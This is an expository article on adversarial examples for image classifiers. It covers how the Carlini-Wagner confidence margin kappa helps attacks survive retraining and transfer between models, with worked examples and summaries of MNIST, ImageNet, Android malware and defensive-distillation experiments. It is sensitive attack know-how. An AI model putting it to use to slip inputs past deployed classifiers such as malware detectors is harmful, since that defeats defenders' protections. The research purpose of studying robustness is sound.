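# Confidence margins in adversarial attacks: why a slack term helps attacks survive retraining and transfer between models

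## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the slack term

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gives the wrong answer. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the input should still resemble a valid one to a human. For example, a photograph might still look like a cat while the classifier labels it a dog. An attacker normally computes the alteration on one trained model, the source model, and may then try the result on a victim model, which can be the same network after retraining or a different network. An alteration only just large enough to fool the source model often fails on the victim. Attackers therefore sometimes require the wrong answer to win by a set margin, called the slack term and written κ (kappa). This usually makes an adversarial example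 more likely to keep working after retraining and to fool other models, but it usually requires a larger alteration.

### From pixels to a class

To a neural network, a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, commonly scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes them through layers of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training. Out come raw scores, one for each class, and these are the logits. A last step, the softmax function, turns logits into probabilities. If Z_i is the logit of class i and there are m classes, the probability of class i is

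exp(Z_i) / (exp(Z_1) + exp(Z_2) + … + exp(Z_m)).

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. The notation follows *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which added κ to the attack's objective.

Suppose a network sorts images into three classes and gives a photograph of a cat the logits 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The probability of cat is then about 98%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a class whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable.

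Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, so their space has 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary, where regions of different classes meet, is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit.

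Attackers also need a measure of how far an altered image is from the original. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and an attacker changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The changes are +0.3, −0.4 and 0. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here 0.5. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 0.4. If the attacker instead changes every pixel by 0.3, the L2 norm rises to about 0.52 and the L-infinity norm falls to 0.3. The first alteration is therefore smaller under the L2 norm, and the second is smaller under the L-infinity norm. Carlini and Wagner do not judge which norm is best, and they note that none matches human perception perfectly.

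### Two ways to pose an attack

An attacker wants a small change to the input and a confident error from the model, but a more confident error usually requires a larger change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than a hundred attack implementations, sorts attacks into two families by how they handle this tradeoff.

A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines this as finding the change δ with the smallest norm such that x + δ is a valid image and the model assigns it a class other than the true class of x. This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts. In a targeted attack, the kind that Carlini and Wagner study, the attacker chooses a wrong class in advance, called the target class, and the model must assign the altered image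 to that class. No formula gives the smallest change directly, so the attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes move the logits fastest, takes a step and repeats. The distance found is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum.

In a maximum-confidence attack, the attacker instead fixes a limit, usually written ε, on the size of the change and looks for the most confident error within that limit.

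The difference can be drawn on a sheet of paper with a vertical line for the decision boundary. The network classes images to the left of the line as cat and images to the right as dog. The photograph is a dot 4 cm to the left of the line, and each centimetre the dot moves to the right raises the dog logit by one relative to the cat logit. The minimum-distance attack moves the dot straight to the line and stops. In practice it stops just beyond the line, because the logits tie on the line itself. It would not stop deeper on the dog side, because a point slightly closer to the photograph would still be classed as dog and would require a smaller change. The same argument holds when the boundary is curved or there are more than two dimensions.

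The maximum-confidence attack may move anywhere within a circle of radius 6 cm around the dot. It ends at the circle's rightmost point, 2 cm past the line, where dog leads by 2 logits. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) give a similar picture in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and note that maximum-confidence examples tend to require more modification but transfer better, meaning that they are better at fooling a victim model other than the source model.

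The argument for going past the boundary predates most work on deep networks. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered a detector that computes a single score and calls a file malicious when the score is above zero. An attacker only needs to push the score just below zero, but the defender can defeat such an attack by adjusting the threshold slightly. They therefore argued that the attacker does better to push the score as low as the limit on changes allows. Shifting the threshold is the simplest way to change a model, and later work on κ relies on the same form of argument.

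The right family of attack depends on its purpose. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, because an attacker who can make larger changes has no reason to stop at the first error. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) favors minimum-distance attacks for measuring robustness, since one run gives the classifier's accuracy under every limit on perturbation size. These positions conflict less than they seem to, and Biggio and Roli also co-wrote *Adversarial Frontiers*, which bases its whole evaluation on minimum-distance attacks. Stopping at the boundary makes sense for measuring how near it is, but an attacker who needs the altered image to work on a model that hasn't been trained yet should go past it.

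### One inequality, changed

The slack term gives a minimum-distance attack some of the depth of a maximum-confidence one. Write t for the target class. A plain targeted attack looks for the smallest change after which

Z_t ≥ Z_i for every other class i.

With the slack term, the condition becomes

Z_t ≥ Z_i + κ for every other class i.

The confidence margin is the logit of the target class minus the highest logit among the other classes. Slack is the amount by which an inequality exceeds its bound, and κ is the minimum slack the attacker will accept, so the margin must be at least κ. At κ = 0, the target logit only has to be at least as high as every other logit.

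The cat photograph shows how this works. The figures are invented, with dog as the target class.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Altered, κ = 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Altered, κ = 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Rejected at κ = 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

In the second row, cat and dog tie at about 48% each. In the third, dog has about 94% of the probability. The last row fails the condition even though dog beats cat by 4, because the condition covers every other class and dog leads fox by only 1.5. Suppose a retrained network, given the same altered images, scores cat one logit higher and dog one logit lower. It classifies the κ = 0 image as cat again, 5 to 3, but still classifies the κ = 3 image as dog, 5 to 4.

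On the sheet of paper, κ = 3 adds a second line, 3 cm to the right of the boundary, which the dot must reach. The change grows from 4 cm to 7 cm. A maximum-confidence attack with a circle of 7 cm would end at the same point, so in this simple drawing the two attacks differ only in which number is fixed. With real images, the choice matters because a fixed ε produces a large margin on one photograph and none on another. A fixed κ guarantees the margin on the source model whenever the search succeeds, but the size of the change varies.

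Carlini and Wagner put κ in the loss function that their search minimises, so that increasing the margin beyond κ does not lower the loss further. They set κ to 0 in their main attacks and mention control over confidence as a side benefit. A value of κ is meaningful only relative to the logits of the source model, because doubling all the weights and biases in a network's last layer would double every margin without changing any prediction.

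### What can change in a model

"Retraining" can mean several things, and the smallest change is a new random seed. Training starts from random weights, so the same data and code with a new seed produce a network with different weights and a somewhat different decision boundary. Even if the new weights are secret, an attacker can still compute adversarial examples on one classifier and replay them on another, hoping that they still work (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*).

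The new network may also learn from a new sample of data. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a small network with the same architecture on each. They then altered the test digits by the least amount that made the first network wrong on all of them. The second network got 5.9% of these wrong, compared with 2.1% of the unaltered digits and 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size, so the attack transferred only weakly. Next they enlarged each alteration without changing its direction, raising the average size from about 0.06 to 0.1. (They measured size as the root mean square change per pixel. For 784 pixels, the L2 norm is 28 times as large, so it rose from about 1.7 to 2.8.) The second network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size.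 Enlarging an alteration moves the image further past the first network's boundary, so the result gives some support for using a margin. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger margin from that of a larger change, because both increased together.

Biggio and Roli credit the 2013 evasion paper with the first transfer experiment. The attacks were computed on a surrogate, a stand-in classifier trained on separate data, and then tested on the real classifier.

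Attacks often transfer less well to a model with a different architecture, meaning a different arrangement of layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and let each pixel value change by at most 16/255, about 6% of its range. A basic iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images. It fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. The attack method also affects transfer. Under the same limit, an attack called GRA, which computes its gradients differently, fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% of images and the transformer on 46.3%.

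Model owners often continue training from their existing weights, perhaps on newer data, instead of starting from random ones. The new boundary then starts out identical to the old one, and how far it moves depends on the length of the additional training and the data used.

The last kind of change is adversarial training, in which the defender adds adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) were early users of it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The modern form repeatedly finds the change within the limit ε that raises the network's loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. This deliberately moves the boundary away from the places where attacks land. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures this way and measured transfer on a subset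 of them. Attacks from ordinary source models left ordinary victims with 32.88% accuracy on average, and adversarially trained victims with 48.09%. When the source model was also adversarially trained, the adversarially trained victims' accuracy was only 13.16%. These results show that the source model matters as much as the victim, but they do not isolate the effect of adversarial training on one model's old attacks, because the sources and victims also differed in architecture and the accuracy figures include images that the victim would have got wrong without an attack.

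### Old attacks and fresh ones

When a model changes, attacks computed earlier often fail even though new attacks computed on the changed model succeed. In the experiment on halves of MNIST, alterations that fooled the first network every time fooled the second 5.9% of the time, while new alterations computed on the second network fooled it every time. The transfer rate, the share of attacks computed on the source model that also fool the victim, measures only whether old attacks still work, so a low rate is not evidence that the new model is hard to attack.

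Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, trains one network, records its softened probabilities for the training images, and then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce them. In early tests, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then used better methods to attack distilled networks directly and succeeded on every image. In a separate test, they generated adversarial examples on an undefended network, raising κ so that it misclassified them with high confidence. The same examples, unchanged, also fooled the distilled network.

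## Why a margin should help: the geometry of two decision boundaries

The geometry of two models' decision boundaries gives a reason to expect high-confidence adversarial examples to transfer from one model to the other, as Carlini and Wagner's did to the distilled network. It also shows how large a margin a given pair of models requires, and for which pairs no margin is large enough.

### Two straight boundaries

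A linear classifier for two classes computes a score, f(x) = w·x + b, by multiplying each pixel by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. In this example, it labels an image dog when f(x) is positive and cat when f(x) is negative. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, where f(x) = 0. If w has length 1, the size of the score is the distance to the boundary, so an image with f(x) = −2 lies 2 units away on the cat side. Dividing w and b by the length of w gives w length 1 without changing any prediction.

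Let the source model have weight vector w and the victim w′, both of length 1, and let θ be the angle between them, so that w·w′ = cos θ. Both models class the clean image as cat. It lies at distance d from the source's boundary and d′ from the victim's. The shortest route to the source's boundary runs along w. The attacker follows it for a distance d and then continues for an overshoot m, which takes the source's score from −d to m. The victim's score rises by only cos θ for each unit travelled, so it ends at

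(d + m) cos θ − d′.

The attack transfers if this is positive. When cos θ is positive, the condition becomes

m > d′/cos θ − d.

If d = d′ = 1 and cos θ = 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, m must exceed 0.11, so the attacker has to enlarge the change by 11%. If cos θ is 0.5 instead, an angle of 60 degrees, m must exceed 1 and the change has to double. No m works when cos θ is zero or negative. The image moves parallel to the victim's boundary if cos θ is zero, so its score stays at −d′ however far it moves. If cos θ is negative, every step takes the image further onto the cat side.

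The overshoot m is a distance, while κ is a difference between logits. If the confidence margin on the source grows by g for each unit travelled, then m = κ/g. A κ of 5 gives an overshoot of 0.5 on a network with g = 10 and an overshoot of 5 on a network with g = 1. The victim's score depends only on the total distance d + m, so when both models are linear, asking for a larger margin has the same effect as making a larger change in the same direction.

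A margin helps in practice only if cos θ is large enough, and it may not be. Two random directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST digits typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.036. At that cosine, with d′ = 1, the attacker would have to move the image 28 units, which is the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Transfer therefore requires something that makes the two weight vectors point in roughly similar directions, and the obvious candidate is the data.

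In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) show that an attack on one linear classifier may not transfer to another, even if both separate the training data perfectly. In their example, the shortest path across either classifier's boundary never crosses the other's. But they also prove that one direction fools every linear classifier that separates the data. This direction is the weight vector of the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

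A boundary's clearance is its distance from the nearest training example. Their theorem shows that the cosine between this shared direction and the victim's weight vector is at least the victim's clearance divided by the best possible clearance. If the victim has half the best clearance, a change of just over 2d′ along the shared direction always succeeds. A further theorem applies to two classifiers trained on independent samples of n examples each. If both classify most of their own data correctly and confidently, and n is large compared with the sizes of the weights and inputs, then with probability at least 1 − 4/n² a single direction works against both classifiers for most examples in both samples. This proves only that the direction exists. An attacker who follows the source's own weight vector may move in a different direction, and the change required may be too large to produce a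 valid image.

A cruder shared direction can be computed from the data alone, without a model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues shifted MNIST images of 3s and 7s by 4 units (in the L2 norm) along the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The digits remained easy to read. The convolutional network lost the least accuracy, which suggests that this direction has less effect on models that transform the image more.

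### The nearest crossing is an unlucky choice

So far we have treated d and d′ as fixed. But a minimum-distance attack selects the point where the source model's boundary is closest to the image, which should make the attack less likely to transfer. This claim is based on a probabilistic argument rather than a measurement.

Retraining a model reproduces the part of its decision boundary that reflects the task, but changes the part that depends on the random initialization and the particular training sample. A search for the nearest crossing tends to end where this second part happened to push the source model's boundary towards the image. Retraining is unlikely to repeat that push in the same place, so the new boundary will usually lie further out, and an attack that stopped at the old boundary will not reach it.

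In a toy example, suppose ten directions lead from the photograph to an error. Along each, the distance to a model's boundary follows a bell curve with an average of 4 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, independently for every direction and every model. The attacker takes the direction with the shortest distance on the source, which will be about 3.2 cm. With no overshoot, the attack fools the victim only if the victim's distance in that direction is shorter than all ten of the source's. All eleven distances come from the same distribution and are equally likely to be the shortest, so the chance is 1 in 11, or 9%. With one direction to choose from, it would be 1 in 2, and with ninety-nine, 1 in 100. With ten directions, an overshoot of about 0.8 cm raises the chance to roughly half, and 1.5 cm raises it to about 90%.

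Assuming that the two models' bumps are fully independent exaggerates the effect. If the models share most of their bumps, the shared part largely determines which direction is shortest, and the chance of transfer at zero overshoot moves back towards one half. It can be higher if the victim is easier to fool than the source. But transfer at zero margin can easily fall well below one half. The 5.9% error on the second network in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment fits this account, as does the low transfer at zero margin among image-forensics detectors trained on different photographs. A wide angle between the models would also produce low figures, so neither result proves that selection is the cause.

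### Gaps between boundaries on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues measured the overshoot that trained models require. For each MNIST test digit, they computed an attack direction from the source's gradient and moved the digit along it in steps of 0.05. They recorded the distances at which the source's and the victim's answers changed. The gap is the absolute difference between these distances, which for a linear pair would be |d′/cos θ − d|.

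With neural networks as source and victim, the mean distance to the source's boundary was 1.64, and the mean gap between the two boundaries was 0.32, about a fifth of that distance. When the victim was adversarially trained, the mean gap rose to 0.63. The attack in this experiment moved each digit by 5 units, more than twice the sum of the mean distance and the larger gap (2.27), which helps explain why such attacks transferred even to the defended network. However, the defence was an early form of adversarial training, so 0.63 may not hold for networks trained with the stronger methods that followed.

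The team repeated the measurement towards the nearest digit of another class and towards random points. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was again smaller than the distance to the boundary.

These are averages, and an attacker needs to know about individual images. A mean gap of 0.32 could mean that every digit has a gap of 0.32, or that 90% of digits have a gap of 0.1 and the other 10% have a gap of 2.3. In the second case, an overshoot just above 0.1 is enough for 90% of digits, but even tripling it isn't enough for the rest. The mean is also taken over absolute values, so it includes digits for which the victim's boundary is nearer and no overshoot is necessary. The gaps were much larger when the source was a support vector machine, a classifier trained to keep its boundary away from the training examples. The authors attribute this to how their implementation handled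 ten classes.

The attacks used by Tramèr and colleagues also differ from those that κ modifies. Theirs followed a single gradient direction instead of searching carefully for the shortest route, so selection had less chance to affect the results. They were also untargeted, whereas a targeted attack has to reach its target class on the victim, and that class may lie beyond the first boundary the attack crosses.

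Overshooting also makes an attack more tolerant of errors in direction. A change exactly as long as the distance d to a flat boundary can reach it in only one direction. A longer change, of length L, reaches it in any direction whose cosine with the shortest route is at least d/L. A lemma proved by Tramèr and colleagues implies that up to (L/d)² mutually perpendicular directions, rounded down, reach the boundary. That is 4 directions when L is twice d and 9 when it is three times d. In their experiments with changes of length 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled a fully connected source network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper fully connected victim. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2. The region where an attack works on both models was therefore much narrower for the convolutional pair.

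They also built a task on which attacks do not transfer. A linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, each learned to tell 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy. Attacks of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels then identified the digit perfectly, and the quadratic model learned to use it. The linear model could not, since no weighted sum of the two pixels separates the classes. After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool, but an ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic model.

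In this example, cos θ is near zero, and no slack term would make an attack transfer. The example is artificial, and the two models belong to different families. A retrained copy of the same network is much less likely to rely on entirely different features, though this is still geometrically possible.

### Gradient size, alignment and variance

Deep networks are not linear, but over a short enough distance they behave almost as if they were. Demontis and colleagues use this to extend the argument to other models. They work with the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An attacker who may change the image by at most ε in the L2 norm moves it by ε along the source's gradient. To a first approximation, the victim's loss then increases by

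ε × S × R.

S is the length of the victim's gradient and measures how sensitive the victim is to small changes in the image. R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which they call gradient alignment. For linear classifiers with unit weight vectors, S is 1, R is cos θ and ε is d + m, so their product is (d + m) cos θ, as before. An attack computed on the victim would have R = 1, so R is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains when the attack is computed on another model.

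Their third quantity, V, is the variance of the source's loss at a given attack point across retrainings on new samples from the same population. A high V means that the loss peak an attacker has found may be specific to one training set.

To test the theory, they trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST, using 5,900 digits for the victims and a separate 5,900 for the sources. They trained a complex and a simpler version of each type of model by varying the regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions. They used maximum-confidence attacks. The table covers the pairs closest to retraining, in which source and victim are the same type of model with the same settings but were trained on different sets of digits. "Direct" means an attack computed on the victim itself, and the percentages are shares of test digits the victim misclassified.

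| Source and victim | Alignment R | Direct, ε = 1 | Transferred, ε = 1 | Direct, ε = 2 | Transferred, ε = 2 | Transferred, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine, weak regularisation | 0.14 | 96% | 9% | 100% | 27% | 83% |
| Linear support vector machine, strong regularisation | 0.88 | 19% | 14% | 79% | 70% | 100% |
| Neural network, no regularisation | 0.65 | 31% | 11% | 90% | 60% | 100% |
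| Neural network, regularised | 0.80 | 21% | 13% | 73% | 58% | 100% |

The first row shows that an attack can lose most of its effect when only the training data change. At ε = 1, direct attacks made the weakly regularised machine misclassify 96% of digits. Attacks computed on its twin made it misclassify 9%, compared with about 3% under no attack. With strong regularisation, direct attacks were far weaker but kept most of their effect when transferred.

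The linear rule roughly predicts these figures. Two of the paper's example digits needed changes of 0.45 and 0.95 to fool a weakly regularised machine. Dividing by the cosine, 0.14, gives 3.2 and 6.8 as the changes that would fool its twin, if the twin's boundary is equally far away. That agrees with a transferred error of 27% at ε = 2 and 83% at ε = 5. Under strong regularisation, the same digits needed changes of 1.7 and 2.35, and dividing by 0.88 gives 1.9 and 2.7. This is only a loose check because it uses two digits and an average cosine, but the rule correctly predicts the contrast between weak and strong regularisation.

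R correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to direct error at ε = 1, across all source-victim pairs for which the team could compute gradients. Simpler sources consistently produced more effective attacks. At ε = 2, attacks computed on the strongly regularised linear machine caused an average error of 69% across the twelve victims, compared with 22% for the weakly regularised one. The simpler models also had lower V, in line with the theory.

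The second data set was Drebin, a collection of Android apps, some of them malicious. The attacker could only add features to a malicious app, so that it would keep working, and ε was the number of features added. An attack transferred between two unregularised neural networks got 27% of malicious apps past the detector with 5 additions, 60% with 10 and 90% with 30. Alignment was less informative here, with a correlation of 0.69 at 5 additions.

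Demontis and colleagues also used photographs of faces, but only to study poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of altering the input to a finished model. The face results are therefore not direct evidence about adversarial examples. In those experiments, the correlation between alignment and the corresponding ratio of errors was only 0.31, and simpler source models had no clear advantage.

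### Peaks that move and boundaries that bend

The linear approximation explains why a retrained copy of a complex model can be hard to fool, but it leaves out a second cause of failure. The attacker starts from the clean image and changes it to increase the loss, stopping at a local optimum, where no small step increases the loss further, although it may be higher elsewhere. A complex model's loss has many small peaks, so the attacker stops at a nearby one. Training the same model on another sample shifts these peaks, and the attacked image may then have a loss low enough for the retrained model to classify it correctly. A heavily regularised model has broader peaks, so the attacker has to change the image more to reach one, but the loss there is also high in the retrained model.

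This is a weakness in the case for κ. The slack term guarantees a minimum confidence margin on the source model, but surviving a shift in the decision boundary requires distance from it. Where confidence rises along a broad slope, a larger margin also puts the input further from the boundary. Where confidence rises in a narrow spike, an attacker can obtain a large margin by moving the input a tiny distance, and a small shift in the spike removes all of it. Researchers studying counterfactual explanations, which also have to survive retraining, therefore consider local smoothness as well as confidence.

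Smoothness has a standard definition. A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance, so β = 0 means a linear function. Apply this to the victim's score, and suppose its gradient has length 1 at the clean image. After a change of total length L = d + m, the victim's score is at least

L cos θ − βL²/2 − d′.

With d = d′ = 1 and cos θ = 0.9, an attack needs an overshoot above 0.11 to transfer to a linear victim. If β = 0.2, the formula guarantees transfer for overshoots between about 0.30 and 6.70. The minimum is almost three times as large, and the overshoot now has a maximum because the victim's boundary could bend away over a long enough path. At β = 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee transfer for any overshoot. The formula assumes the worst case, so an attack can still succeed where transfer isn't guaranteed.

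Curvature can also help the attacker. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train several models that don't share each other's mistakes, includes a proof that perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent transfer. Two boundaries can run arbitrarily close together and still be perpendicular (cos θ = 0) almost everywhere. For example, they could be sawtooth lines with tiny teeth, one rising wherever the other falls. An input pushed well past one line has then crossed the other as well. The result for linear classifiers, that no overshoot works at cos θ = 0, therefore carries over only to smooth models. By the bounds in *TRS*, smooth models with perpendicular gradients have low transfer.

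### A lower bound on transfer

In September 2026 a different kind of argument appeared, one that uses probabilities instead of distances. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, study targeted attacks on images to which they have added a second object, the carrier. They prove that a victim drawn at random from some population of models assigns the target class with probability at least

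1 − 2D/γ².

γ and D are both defined relative to an assumed ideal classifier that nobody can observe, whose probabilities reflect what an image really shows. γ is the ideal classifier's probability for the target class minus its highest probability for any other class, so it is not the margin on the source model. D is an upper limit on the victims' average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the ideal classifier at the attacked image, rather than the average disagreement between models. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical.

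The proof has two steps. First, if a victim's divergence from the ideal is D_m, Pinsker's inequality implies that the two differ by at most √(D_m/2) in the probability of any class. In the worst case, the target class loses that much and its closest rival gains as much, so the victim's margin is at least γ − √(2D_m), which is positive whenever D_m is below γ²/2. Second, divergence is never negative and averages D across victims, so Markov's inequality implies that at most a share 2D/γ² of victims have a divergence of γ²/2 or more. The remaining victims all assign the target class.

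With D = 0.05 and γ = 0.8, the bound is 1 − 0.1/0.64, or about 84%. With the same D and γ = 0.1, it is 1 − 0.1/0.01 = −9, so there is no guarantee. The bound is positive only when γ exceeds about 0.32, and it then rises steeply to 37.5% at γ = 0.4. At γ = 1, the largest possible value of γ, the bound is still only 90%.

The theorem requires γ to be positive, which rules out most of the attacks discussed so far. The ideal classifier assigns a high cat probability to a photograph that still looks like a cat, even if a network misclassifies it. The photograph's γ for the target class dog is negative, so the theorem does not apply. The bound suits images that contain something like the target class, as some of the carrier images do.

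The same paper's experiments show that an attack can succeed on the source network but rarely transfer to others. An attack with no carrier made the source network assign the target class in 93.33% of 600 trials, but made five other networks do so in only 0.20% on average. With a carrier from the target class, the other networks ranked the target among their top five answers in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the method. Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, but those networks already ranked the target class in their top five in about 36% of cases before any attack, because an object of that class was visible. The experiments do not test the bound itself, because Jiang and colleagues could not measure γ.

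The proof doesn't require the reference classifier to be ideal, so the source model can take its place, which gives a version closer to the purpose of κ. γ then becomes the source's probability margin, and D limits the victims' average divergence from the source at the attacked image. With two classes, γ is 0.1 when κ is 0.2 and 0.8 when κ is about 2.2. By κ = 5, γ has reached 0.99 and can hardly grow, so the bound doesn't justify raising κ from 10 to 20, although the distance argument does.

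The remaining difficulty in this version is D. The attacker chose the image because the source gets it wrong, so the victims may disagree with the source far more on this image than on ordinary photographs. If the source gives dog 90% and cat 10%, while a victim gives dog 20% and cat 80%, the divergence is about 1.15. Once the average divergence reaches 0.5, the bound is zero for every γ. A higher κ improves the guarantee only if D grows more slowly than γ².

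## Two digit classifiers trained on different halves of the data

The geometry doesn't determine how large a margin an attack needs to transfer between two real networks. Carlini and Wagner measured this in 2016, in a short experiment in a paper mostly about breaking a defence. They trained two networks on different halves of MNIST, attacked one at increasing values of κ, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. This was the first clear test of the slack term, and other researchers have since run similar tests with different attacks, networks and images.

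### Where the search stops

The attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × max( max{Z_i : i ≠ t} − Z_t, −κ ).

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image x. The second uses the logits of x′, and its inner difference is the negative of the confidence margin, so the term falls as the margin grows until the outer maximum holds it at −κ. Once the margin exceeds κ, only the distance term still changes, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original. The constant c sets how much the distance term can increase in exchange for each extra logit of margin.

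In this example, which uses invented figures, the image is a handwritten 4 and the target class is 9. Each unit of distance lowers the logit for 4 by four and raises the logit for 9 by four, while the logits for the other digits stay well below both.

| Distance | Logit of 4 | Logit of 9 | Margin | Total at κ = 0, c = 0.5 | Total at κ = 20, c = 1.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | −2 | −16 | 8 | 18 |
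| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | **4** | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 4.5 | −4 | 16 | 20 | 20.25 | **−2.25** |
| 5 | −6 | 18 | 24 | 25 | 2.5 |

At κ = 0, the total is lowest 2 units from the original, where the two digits tie. At κ = 20, it is lowest at 4.5 units, where 9 leads by 20. For each κ, the table uses the smallest c that takes the search to that distance. With κ = 20 and c = 0.5, the search would still stop at 2 units, where the digits tie.

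Carlini and Wagner therefore find c by binary search, raising it when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds. Starting with a very high c works less well because the first steps then go in whichever direction raises the margin fastest, regardless of distance. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they write it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w, which can take any value.

### Why the margin is in logits

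With two classes, if one leads by m logits, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). A lead of 5 gives 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. In 32-bit floating point, the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the lead passes about 17. An attacker who set the margin as a probability could hardly distinguish a lead of 10 from a lead of 15, and could not distinguish 20 from 40.

Using probabilities in the loss also makes the search harder. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST images. With random target classes, the loss based on the difference between logits found an adversarial example for every image. The same loss computed from probabilities succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how the search kept pixels within range. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and one half near the closest adversarial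 example, so no single value of c suited the whole path between them.

Transfer can keep improving after the source model's confidence has reached 100%. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, attacked VGG-16 using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested the results on ResNet-50. VGG-16's confidence reached 100% almost at once, but its highest logit and the transfer rate kept rising. The attack did not limit how much an image could change, so larger changes may account for much of the rise in transfer.

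A variation in the same paper complicates the case for κ. Ozbulak and colleagues raised two target classes together, which kept the source model's confidence in the leading one at about 60%, a margin of only 0.4 logits. Transfer still increased as both logits grew, probably because both classes were wrong and their lead over the true class kept growing even though the margin between them did not. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs a large lead only over the true class, whereas κ also requires one over the other wrong classes.

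### What the two halves showed

Carlini and Wagner trained two networks of the same design, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, on different halves of the training digits. The share of attacks that also fooled the second network rose linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, then stayed at nearly 100% up to κ = 40.

The networks shared a design and a training procedure, so a difference in architecture cannot explain why attacks failed at low κ. The remaining explanations are the different samples of digits and randomness in training. Szegedy and colleagues had lengthened finished alterations without changing their direction. This experiment goes further by running the search again for each κ, so the alteration could change direction as well as size.

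The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the size of the change, and the 2016 paper gives no distances for it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) reused the design as a baseline in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and reported a distance. Their high-confidence attacks transferred 98% of the time with an average L2 change of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for ordinary minimum-distance attacks on an undefended network. They also say that people begin to notice the change at about 3.81. Near-certain transfer on MNIST therefore took a change about two and a half times as large, which was probably visible.

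High-confidence attacks need less extra distortion when the attacker already has part of the system. In another test from 2017, the attacker had the victim's classifier, but only a copy of its adversarial-example detector, trained on the other half of the data. Low-confidence attacks got past the real detector 84% of the time. High-confidence attacks did so 98% of the time, with only 28% more distortion. Neither test covers victims with a different architecture, and Carlini and Wagner themselves warn against relying on MNIST alone.

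### A distilled victim

Defensive distillation softens probabilities by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature T, while both networks train. The second network then runs without the division, so its logits are about T times larger than usual and its probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1.

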